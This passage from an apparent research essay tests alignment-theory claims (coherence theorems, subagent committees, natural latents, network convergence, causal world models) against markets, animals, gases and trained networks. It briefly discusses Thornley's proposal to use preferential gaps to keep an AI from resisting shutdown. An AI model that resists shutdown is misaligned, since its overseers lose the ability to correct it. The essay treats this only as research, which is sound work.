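If the traders are equally rich, *w* is 0.5 and an apple costs 1 sack. If the first trader has 80 per cent of the wealth, an apple costs 1.5 sacks.

Suppose there are two such towns, one with *w* at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. A traveller offers each town the chance to buy or sell a few apples at 1.2 sacks apiece. The first town sells apples and the second buys some. Both towns own exactly the same things, so a single consumer whose utility depended only on what the town owns would have made the same choice in both.

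Yet the traveller can't exploit either town. The traders have already made every worthwhile trade with each other, and each refuses any deal that would leave them worse off. So no series of deals can leave a town with fewer apples and less grain than it started with.

As long as *w* stays fixed, a town acts like one consumer who spends (1 + *w*)/3 of their money on apples. People's spending patterns then do not depend on how rich they are, and everyone's share of total income is constant, which is one of the special cases that Kirman lists. An economist who watched only one town while wealth shares were steady would conclude that the coherence theorem had passed its test. But a change in prices can shift those shares. In the first town, the first trader holds twice as many apples as the second, so if outside demand pushed the price of an apple from 1 sack to 4, that trader's share of the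 wealth would rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

Nate Soares of MIRI gives a similar example, with peppers and mushrooms, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, his write-up of their argument. He notes that the example depends on unequal starting wealth. Wentworth told him that other utility functions remove this dependence, but Soares had not constructed such a case himself.

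The general results are more damaging than the example. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and others showed that when economists add up the demands of many perfect maximisers, the total is guaranteed to have only three properties: it changes smoothly with prices, stays within the total budget, and depends only on relative prices. Almost any pattern with these properties could come from some group of perfect maximisers. Even where a representative agent exists, it may be a poor guide to what people want. Kirman describes a numerical example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers the first of two situations, although both people it represents prefer the second.

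Economists differ, however, in what they mean by a representative agent. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the representative's preferences to be a weighted average of people's utilities. They find that this is possible only if utilities are linear, so that a person's hundredth apple adds as much utility as the first. This result rules out one kind of representative but not others. Alignment researchers who searched this literature for a general proof that a market has no utility function of any kind did not find one. Counterexamples like the two towns still refute the claim that every unexploitable market maximises a utility function over its total holdings.

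### Wentworth's committee

The coherence theorems assume that a system's preferences depend only on the options in front of it. The theorems therefore exclude path dependence, where preferences also depend on the system's history. In a market, the distribution of wealth reflects that history, and it cannot be traded away like apples or grain.

Wentworth's first answer, in 2019, was to replace the single maximiser with a committee of subagents. Each member has a utility function, and the committee changes what it has only if no member objects. Suppose one member cares only about pepperoni on a pizza and another only about mushrooms. The committee will refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Nobody can exploit it, but it isn't indifferent between the pizzas, because adding a small bribe that only one member valued would not make it swap.

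He showed that a committee like this can reproduce any preferences over a finite list of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. It can also represent path-dependent preferences. If someone prefers New York to Boston after visiting Washington but Boston to New York after visiting Philadelphia, the theorist treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different options. No single choice can take the person from one to the other, so the person needs no preference between them.

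The new theory describes markets better than the old one, but markets prompted it, so they can't test it independently. It is also easier to satisfy, because only a circle of preferences can refute it, and splitting options by their history can often explain the circle away, as with the fruit trader. Wentworth guessed that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating, and said that the real test would eventually be to look for subagents inside bacteria and neural networks. He thought the theory needed more work first, because his proof did not cover uncertainty.

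One objection was that this result, like the coherence theorems, concerns only behaviour. Wentworth replied by conjecturing that evolution should improve committees more easily than other designs. If evolution alters one member of a committee, the result is still a committee and still avoids going in circles, whereas a random change to another design is more likely to make it wasteful. The mathematics of the committee does not establish this conjecture, but researchers could test it in simulated evolution, much as Kashtan and Alon tested modularity.

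Hidden wealth does not always mean that a market has several goals. Suppose two equally rich gamblers bet with each other on a coin and both follow the Kelly criterion. One thinks the chance of heads is 60 per cent and the other thinks it is 40. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads will cost 50 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If the coin lands heads, the first gambler ends up with 60 per cent of the money, and the price for the next toss is

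0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A single person who started by giving each gambler's view an even chance of being right, and updated by Bayes' rule, would arrive at exactly the same prices. The distribution of wealth in this market records past tosses. It is the same kind of hidden variable that rules out a utility function in the two towns, but here it helps to make the market look like one rational agent.

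### Would the subagents make a deal?

Soares objected that Wentworth's traders were passing up gains available to them. In the dialogue, a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, receives two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off. Soares thinks that competent traders would find a way to do this, and that a group of them would therefore act like a single agent with preferences about who gets what.

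This persuaded Wentworth that his original claim was wrong, and *Why Not Subagents?* works out the argument. In its example, John and David share a pizza and rate three toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

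Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, John averages 1.5 points and David 2. If each promises in advance not to use his veto, John averages 2 and David 2.5. Now suppose that the second situation is three times as common as the first. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David would lose, because they would swap away his favourite topping too often. But if John gives up his veto completely and David gives up his with a probability of one third, they have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Both gain a quarter of a point on average.

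Wentworth and Lorell argue that such deals remain available as long as the group's preferences have this kind of gap, and that a group that has made all of them is a utility maximiser. They point out several weak spots. John and David have to expect the same offers, and their bargaining must not break down. Both also have to think ahead when they sign the contract, although in the model they ignore the future when they trade.

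The essay ends with a challenge to economists who think that real markets have no representative agent. If they are right, an outsider could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains, so someone should be getting rich by doing this. Economists have tested a closely related idea, full insurance. If everyone in a community fully insured everyone else, good and bad luck would not change their relative positions, and the community could behave like a single consumer. In 1994 Robert Townsend tested for full insurance in three poor farming villages in southern India. He found that a household's consumption moved with the village average and depended surprisingly little on its own income or illness, but he still rejected full insurance.

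Larger economies do worse. Orazio Attanasio and Steven Davis found in 1996 that when the wages of more and less educated Americans diverged, so did their consumption. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (2008), An, Chang and Kim built a model economy whose members can't fully insure themselves. To explain the economy's totals as the choices of one household, they had to give that household an unstable or oddly shaped utility function. Economists often find the same with American data.

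People do strike some of the deals that Soares expected, but many are missing, partly because nobody can write or enforce a contract for every eventuality. Wentworth made a similar point about bodies, where the pancreas and the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, do not negotiate side deals over energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems avoid exploitation without taking every sure gain, but he did not think this mattered much for alignment, because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to take the gains. Markets are a good place to test a theory of existing agents. Whether advanced AI would also miss such deals depends on what prevents them, and an AI whose parts can inspect one another and keep promises might not face the same obstacles.

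### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves what alignment researchers have taken coherence theorems to prove. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions, but it doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments, such as the one about rain tickets, do involve a sure loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

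Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent whose preferences are incomplete can still choose when it has to. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. This differs from indifference, because someone who was indifferent would take the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this attitude a preferential gap, and no single utility function can represent it.

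An opponent could try to exploit the gap. The opponent offers the egg, persuades the person to take the album instead, and then swaps the album for the same egg minus a dollar. The person has no preference at either step but ends up with something worse than they could have had. They can avoid this by never settling for something worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know in advance which offers are coming, this policy never makes them act against a preference and only decides choices that their preferences left open.

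In the pizza case, by contrast, the agent loses by refusing a first swap that would have led to a better one. Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell with a broader rule against any sequence of trades that is worse by all of the agent's standards than another available sequence. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered that an agent can apply the rule to probabilities, and that an agent that never learns of a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences because of it. He conceded that an agent with preferential gaps may not mind losing them, which is a difficulty for his proposal to use such gaps to keep an AI from resisting shutdown.

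Thornley is right that completeness is an assumption and that nobody has derived it from the avoidance of exploitation alone. As he accepts, evolution or a designer could still produce complete preferences by favouring agents that do better in the situations they usually meet. How often this happens is an empirical question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists both Wentworth and Thornley among the critics of preference-based approaches, and objects that most alignment work has yet to take such criticism into account.

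### One test for rats, people and language models

Economists can test for utility maximisation in any subject that can spend a budget. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars a day. On Monday apples cost 1 dollar and loaves cost 2, and she buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two loaves. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for 8 dollars, so her choice on Monday suggests she prefers Monday's basket, and her choice on Tuesday suggests she prefers Tuesday's. No fixed utility function that always increases with more food can explain both choices.

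In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that contradictions of this kind, including longer chains of them, are the only thing that can go wrong. Let *x*ₜ be the basket bought on day *t* and *p*ₜ the list of prices that day. If there are no contradictions, it is possible to find a number *U*ₜ and a positive number *λ*ₜ for each day, such that for every pair of days *s* and *t*

*U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

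Here *U*ₜ is the utility of the basket and *λ*ₜ is what an extra dollar was worth on day *t*. The last term is the difference in cost between the two baskets at day *t*'s prices. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist. If they do, they define a utility function that accounts for every purchase.

Unlike the utility function in Shah's construction, this one may depend only on what the subject gets, must increase with more of it, and must stay the same throughout, so some choices would contradict the theory. Afriat also proposed an index of how badly the theory fails. It is the largest number, up to 1, by which an economist can multiply every budget, when judging what the subject could have afforded, without finding a contradiction. The shopper scores 0.8 because each basket she rejected cost 80 per cent of her budget. A score means little unless it is compared with that of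 someone choosing at random, because budgets that hardly overlap give few chances for a contradiction.

In the 1970s John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats a daily allowance of lever presses to spend on root beer and a sweet cocktail mixer. They set each drink's price by changing how much a press delivered. When they raised the price of root beer, lowered the price of the mixer, and adjusted the allowance so that the rats could still buy their old combination, the rats switched towards the mixer. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported that capuchin monkeys with 12 tokens to spend on food also bought more of whichever food became cheaper, as the theory requires.

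William Harbaugh and colleagues gave the test to children, who chose among bundles of snacks and juice. Only about a quarter of the seven-year-olds made no contradictory choices, compared with roughly six in ten of the eleven-year-olds. Undergraduates hardly did better than the eleven-year-olds. In a later experiment that Harbaugh worked on, a roundworm with 302 neurons passed the test when choosing between two bacterial foods.

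*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi et al., 2014) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel each made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, one of which was then picked with equal odds to pay out. The average consistency score was 0.88, while simulated people who chose at random averaged about 0.66. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. This is evidence that the index measures something outside the laboratory, though it does not show that consistency makes people richer.

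In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. They gave it budgets to spend in four kinds of task, involving risk, time, other people and food. Its average scores were above 0.99 in all four, while human volunteers scored between about 0.96 and 0.99. However, the model's scores depended on how the experimenters worded the choices.

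*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested newer models without budgets. It asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence, and fitted a utility function to the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled preferences were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). The paper concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, disputed that kind of conclusion. It found that small changes in the format of a question could greatly change a model's apparent cultural preferences.

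The method also does not answer Thornley's question. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. A model with a preferential gap could answer the same way. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model then chose it reliably.

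### How little consistency says about goals

A program or person can easily get a perfect score of 1 without weighing up the options. A one-line program that always spends half its money on each good scores 1, because it behaves like a maximiser of √(*ag*). A person in the Dutch experiment also scores 1 if they put everything into the first account every time, even when the same money would buy a larger payout in the second at the same odds.

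A group can look consistent even if no one in it is. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that people who choose at random along their budget lines still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. If their choices are spread evenly along the line, they spend half their money on each good on average, so a large group of them looks just like the one-line program. This is a problem for anyone who pools data from many subjects. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* warns that people who all satisfy one theory may together behave as if they satisfied a rival. *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* describes an economy that is averse to risk as a whole even though everyone in it likes risk.

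The range of subjects that pass is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A roundworm follows its chemical senses, while GPT-3.5 learned from text that includes many people's choices and many economics exercises. Unless the same mechanism produced both results, the worm's success is little evidence about the model or about an advanced AI.

The index can even stay high despite the failure that led Wentworth to revise his theory. Suppose the two traders now receive money to spend. At first the second trader gets all of it, 100 dollars, and apples and grain both cost 1 dollar. The traders buy 33 apples and 67 sacks of grain. Later the first trader gets all the money, now 141 dollars, and apples cost 2 dollars while grain still costs 1. They buy 47 of each. Each time they could have bought the other basket and had money left over, so the pair fails Afriat's test. But its score is 0.94, well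 above the Dutch average, and with these two traders no other prices or transfers of wealth could lower the score further.

To find hidden state of this kind, an experimenter has to change the subject's history or expectations while keeping the outcomes the same. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos did this with their capuchins. Two sellers each handed over one piece of apple half the time and two pieces the other half. One seller always showed one piece first and sometimes added a second, while the other always showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys bought from the first seller 71 per cent of the time. In another test, both sellers always handed over one piece, but one of them showed two first. The monkeys chose the seller who showed only one 79 per cent of the time.

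## How to test a theory of abstraction on physical systems and trained networks

The tests on monkeys and traders needed subjects that make choices. A theory of abstraction is easier to test in one respect, because it concerns what an observer can usefully know about a system, and that system can be as simple as a box of gas.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away. The second, human compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, such as "chair" or "tree". The third, convergence, is that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. If all three are true, an AI will probably have concepts close to ours, and researchers can hope to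 find them inside it.

Researchers can test each claim with an experiment. They can simulate a physical system in detail, measure what information about one part reaches distant parts, and check whether people already have a word for that information. To test convergence, they can train networks in a simulated world whose abstractions are easy to list, and look for those abstractions inside the networks. *The Plan − 2025 Update* similarly separates "territory-first" work, which starts from physical systems, from "mind-first" work, which starts from trained networks.

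### What survives in a box of gas

Suppose a physicist knows the position and velocity of every molecule in a sealed, insulated box of air to thirty decimal places. When two molecules collide, a tiny error in where they touch becomes a larger error in the directions they leave, and the error in their positions then grows until they collide again. In ordinary air, each collision multiplies a small error by a hundred or more, so all thirty decimal places are lost after about fifteen collisions. A molecule collides several billion times a second, so this takes a few billionths of a second, and starting with sixty decimal places would only double that time.

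Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another but can't change the total. They don't create or destroy molecules, and the box keeps its size. The physicist can therefore still rely on the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The best remaining prediction about speeds is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, in which the share of molecules with speed *v* is proportional to

*v*² exp(−*mv*²/2*kT*).

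Here *m* is the mass of a molecule, *k* is a constant of nature and *T* is the temperature, which depends only on the energy per molecule. Nothing else about the starting state appears in the formula.

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem extends this reasoning from time to distance. It applies to a series of layers around some part of a system, where each layer affects the next. The information that a layer carries about the centre can't rise from one layer to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth showed that it levels off above zero only if some quantity passes from layer to layer exactly.

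The telephone theorem is named after the children's game. If a row of people whisper "yes" or "no" and each mishears one time in ten, the message is right about 55 per cent of the time after ten people and less than 51 per cent after twenty. But the theorem describes the limit of an endlessly long row, and people care about ordinary distances. If each person mishears only one time in a thousand, the message is still right 91 per cent of the time after a hundred people, though it too is eventually lost. A useful concept might therefore rest on information that fades slowly.

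The gas illustrates the theory but hardly tests it, because physicists knew the answer long before Wentworth worked on it. A system with a less obvious answer would make a better test. In the 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a row of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put all the energy into one slow wave and expected it to spread over every possible pattern of vibration. Instead, nearly all of it later returned to the original wave, so total energy was a poor summary of the row's state. Before looking at the simulation, a theorist could try to work out from the equations of such a system what information persists besides total energy.

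Wentworth wanted to build a program that takes in a detailed simulation and returns its natural abstractions. He had a version for linear systems and hoped to treat other systems as linear in small regions. He explains in the six-month update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that this plan failed because of chaos. The information that chaos erases depends on the system's whole path, so examining a small region can't reveal it. Averaging over every unknown detail by brute force would take far too long for any realistic system. Wentworth still thought at the end of 2021 that he was very close to such a program, but the following year's attempt on the Game of Life failed.

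### Natural latents

The current form of the theory uses latents, variables that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent Λ natural over two observed parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions.

The mediation condition is that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once an observer knows Λ, learning about one part tells them nothing more about the other:

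P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).

The redundancy condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, seeing either part must leave only a little uncertainty about Λ. This remaining uncertainty, measured in bits, is H(Λ | *X*₁) for the first part and H(Λ | *X*₂) for the second.

For example, a machine prints tickets in pairs. The two tickets in a pair share a colour, red or blue, but each has its own random serial number. The colour is a natural latent, because either ticket shows it and the tickets have nothing else in common. In the gas, the temperature is likewise a natural latent for two well-separated regions.

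Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the tickets, but Alice explains them by colour and Bob by which of fifty ink bottles the machine used. If Bob's variable accounts for everything the tickets share, it must also determine their colour, which they share. Alice can therefore translate her concept into Bob's terms without knowing those terms in advance.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first ticket as his explanation. This satisfies mediation, since someone who knows the first ticket can't learn anything more about it from the second. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's concept must then be recoverable from the first ticket alone. Bob could also have chosen the second ticket, so her concept must be recoverable from either ticket alone, which is the redundancy condition.

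The guarantee also holds approximately. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation with an error of ε₁ bits and Alice's satisfies redundancy with an error of ε₂, then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, because the two majorities rarely differ unless the coin is nearly fair. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so ε₁ is zero. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch.

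Neither variable in this example is a perfect natural latent. The majority fails mediation, because 900 heads in one batch suggest about 900 in the other, while 510 heads suggest far fewer. The exact bias fails redundancy, because two batches from a fair coin typically give estimates about two percentage points apart. Rounding the bias down to the nearest tenth helps with redundancy. By a rough calculation, one batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded figure, but the batches still share nearly a bit of information that the rounding removed. Finer rounding reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error. Researchers would have to measure how close a concept like "tree" comes to meeting both conditions.

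The guarantee also depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions and dividing the world into the same two parts. It doesn't cover a simple organism or a small network that tracks only some of what the parts share. Even when it applies, it shows only that a translation exists, and Alice still has to find it. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

### What researchers have checked so far

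Mathematicians can check the theorems without any data. In 2023 *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, gave a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem and criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether the world contains many natural latents. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell do the calculation for the coin example and argue informally for the gas and a biased die, but they report no measurements of a real system.

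*The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) reports that several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics had not yet produced anything notable. The successful calculation that Wentworth reported in 2022 used a small network trained on handwritten digits.

Wentworth and Lorell list many of the remaining gaps in their theory in the 2025 update. The theory might show which variables belong in a high-level law, but not the law itself. For a gas, it might pick out pressure, volume and temperature without showing how they are related. It shows what information passes between parts of a system, but shows little about the form in which to represent it. They also have no efficient way to get from a high-level summary to a realistic arrangement of the details. And they don't know why diagrams of boxes joined by lines, such as circuit diagrams, suit so many different systems.

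They understand the mind-first side less well. They want to know how networks come to represent patterns in the world, so that they could examine a network to learn which abstractions its surroundings contain. They describe this question as wide open.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Other researchers have collected much more data on convergence, mostly without using Wentworth's theory. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are approaching the same statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite it as evidence that different networks largely converge on common internal representations.

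A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are neighbours. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to the language model, then counted how many of the pictures in the first set had their captions in the second. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were also more alike than those that performed badly.

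Huh and colleagues suggested that few representations work well for many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find them. They also noted that models that receive different information may never converge completely. For example, touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

Three studies from 2026 cast doubt on how much the networks share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some common measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers raise the score by chance, and when networks have more layers, there are more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and checked how far the true score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction,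 the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then searched for neighbours among many more pictures. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures, but 0.8 per cent in a collection of 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared many neighbours in the larger collections. Vision and language models still agreed on broad categories,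 and their overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Recent language models did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. Randomly initialised models scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of how similar networks' internal representations are, and trained models scored 0.612. Some of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their shared design. Both scores may be too high, however, because CKA is one of the measures that a network's size can inflate.

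*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in both scale and what they compare. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over all layers. They found that corrected CKA at fixed layers still tended to rise with language model size. They consider it an open question whether networks' overall structure converges.

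This evidence gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support, but less than Wentworth and Lorell suggest. Agreement on broad categories is roughly what the hypothesis implies, since a natural abstraction leaves out most of the detail. But the theory did not predict at what level of detail the agreement would stop, and the agreement could have other explanations. People wrote the captions and chose the pictures, so the networks may have picked up human categories from their data rather than from the world. Most of these networks also learn by gradient descent. A commenter on the 2025 update noted that such methods can hardly learn a solution unless its parts are useful on their own, so minds that learn differently might find different abstractions.

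The measures also don't test what the theorem is about. Two networks could both represent the temperature of a gas exactly and still differ in which inputs they place close together, because one also represents the container's shape and the other its colour. A more direct test would check whether the temperature can be calculated from each network's internal state. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues for a similar change, from measuring how similar representations are to studying how a network uses them in a task.

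Models of matter avoid some of these problems because physics determines much of what they have to learn. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, including some that take molecules as input in the form of strings of letters and others that take the positions of atoms in space. As models got better at predicting the energy of materials, their representations became more like those of the best model. But when given structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. High similarity can therefore mean that the models have all lost the same information. They also found that training data influenced the representations more than a model's design did, which counts against the claim that the representations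 come from the world alone.

### An image editor as a test

Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to get feedback by building something people would use. Their unsuccessful image editor was based on an existing image-generating network. They planned to find natural latents among the network's internal variables and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head, for example, without disturbing the rest of the picture.

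To save time, they tried the easiest option at every step. They knew it might not work but expected to at least learn something. The results were about as good as those on the handwritten digits, where Wentworth had been content to move anything in any natural way.

The editor's failure is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. Natural latents might not match human concepts, the network might represent the latents in a form that Wentworth and Lorell did not look for, or the shortcuts might have made a sound method fail. Success would have been ambiguous too, since it might have shown only that the editor was useful. Wentworth and Lorell could have learned more by building a second editor that chose its internal variables by a standard method, and asking users to compare the editors without telling them which was which.

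A fluid simulator, the other product they considered, would be easier to judge because anyone could compare it with existing simulators. Engineers now decide by hand which details of a flow a simulation can leave out. If natural latents could identify those details automatically, the simulator should be more accurate for the same amount of computing.

Several researchers questioned the choice of images, and one argued that text is cleaner and closer to the concepts people already have. Wentworth replied that this closeness was the problem, because people have already done the abstracting when they write. He wants to understand how concepts arise from the physical world, and pixels have a simpler relation to it than words do. Another researcher answered that many laws of how networks learn are probably the same for images and text. The choice therefore depends on the question, and someone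 studying how networks learn could use either.

A different commenter asked why Wentworth did not work with fields like computational biology and artificial life, which have more experience applying theory to real systems. He replied that these fields had little general theory to apply, and that artificial life, as far as he had seen, mostly consisted of interesting simulations. He considered Alon's textbook the best example of real theory in biology, but too narrow for his purposes.

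### Are the examples too simple?

Some critics think a theory built on gases and dice can't explain much about concepts in general. One commenter on the 2025 update compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Another complained that the theory doesn't distinguish a particular object, such as one tree, from a category, such as trees in general. Wentworth and Lorell have since applied natural latents to categories, and they call the theory a foothold rather than a finished account. This is a fair reply to the charge of overclaiming, but the theory still needs harder examples.

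The examples might also be unrepresentative. People prefer to explain things that have simple explanations, so the concepts in textbooks may reflect human limits more than the world. One commenter gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. Nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C, because too many interactions between molecules affect the result, so no textbook contains a diagram of them. Another commenter thought that simple rules and comparisons with other molecules might explain why it isn't −108°C. Researchers could reduce this selection bias by choosing systems at random from a large class of simulations and counting how many have a short summary of what matters at a distance.

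A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that abstractions can be useful without being unique. Science shows that useful abstractions exist, but rival schools often describe the same phenomenon in different terms. The theorem partly resolves this objection, because two natural latents over the same observations must contain the same information. Rival schools might still disagree about which observations to explain, or use concepts that aren't natural latents.

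### Concepts that depend on the mind

Even if concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds work, an AI can still learn them, because human minds are part of the world it has to predict. Suppose researchers record two audiences hearing the same comedian on different nights. If either audience's laughter is enough to work out which jokes are funny, and the two audiences' laughter has nothing else in common, then funniness is a natural latent over the audiences. Any model that explains everything the two recordings have in common would then contain enough information to work out which jokes are funny, whether or not it has anything like a sense of humour. Researchers could use such recordings to check these conditions, and might find that audiences from different cultures share too little for the conditions to hold.

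Human values are harder to test. The commenter who doubted that love and humour are natural concepts for an AI also argued that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that depend on human psychology. No recording shows what someone would value after a century of thought, so there may be no two observations that both reveal it. Another commenter added that an AI could have a concept of human values without its developers being able to use it as the AI's goal. An AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to have the concept, but its developers would still have to find it and make the AI pursue it.

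## How to test claims about agents on trained neural networks

Trained neural networks resemble advanced AI more closely than bacteria, markets or gases do. Developers will probably train advanced AI by gradient descent too, so the case that it shares a mechanism with today's networks is stronger than the case for the other test fields. Researchers can also record every number inside a network, change any of them and repeat the training from the start, which biologists can't do with a cell.

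Researchers have taken the claim that a capable agent must contain a world model from theorem to measurement. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied the claim in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Supporters of the claim often cited a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof shows much less than the title suggests, only that under strong assumptions the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A thermostat stuck on "off" also does this, so doing it does not require a world model.

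Wentworth discussed this gap in 2021 and proved a stronger version. In his version, the regulator has to condense its observations before it learns which task it faces, and it does best by keeping the probability of each possible state of the system. It needs a model because it has to be ready for many tasks. Two later theorems from Google DeepMind also assume an agent that can handle many situations.

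### Coping with changes in the world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the world as a set of variables, some of which cause others. An agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. Its regret, *δ*, is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. An experimenter then changes the world, for example by fixing a variable's value, and tells the agent about the change.

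Suppose the agent bets on whether a lamp is on. The experimenter announces that they will turn the lamp on by hand with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. If the lamp is on by itself with probability *p*, the chance that it is on is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and the agent should change its bet from "off" to "on" when this chance passes one half. An agent that changes its bet at *q* = 0.375 is acting as if *p* were 0.2. The experimenter can find out whether a nearby switch controls the lamp by repeating the test with the switch forced up and then forced down.

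Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides perfectly after every change of this kind, its decisions almost always determine the full causal structure behind its score, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the agent has a small regret *δ*, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to *δ*, and the model may miss weak causes. They simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how the errors grow.

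These assumptions are strong. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't see. Its decision must also have no effect on the other variables that determine its score, which excludes most of the tasks people want agents for. Richens and Everitt expect the second assumption can be removed.

### Achieving many goals

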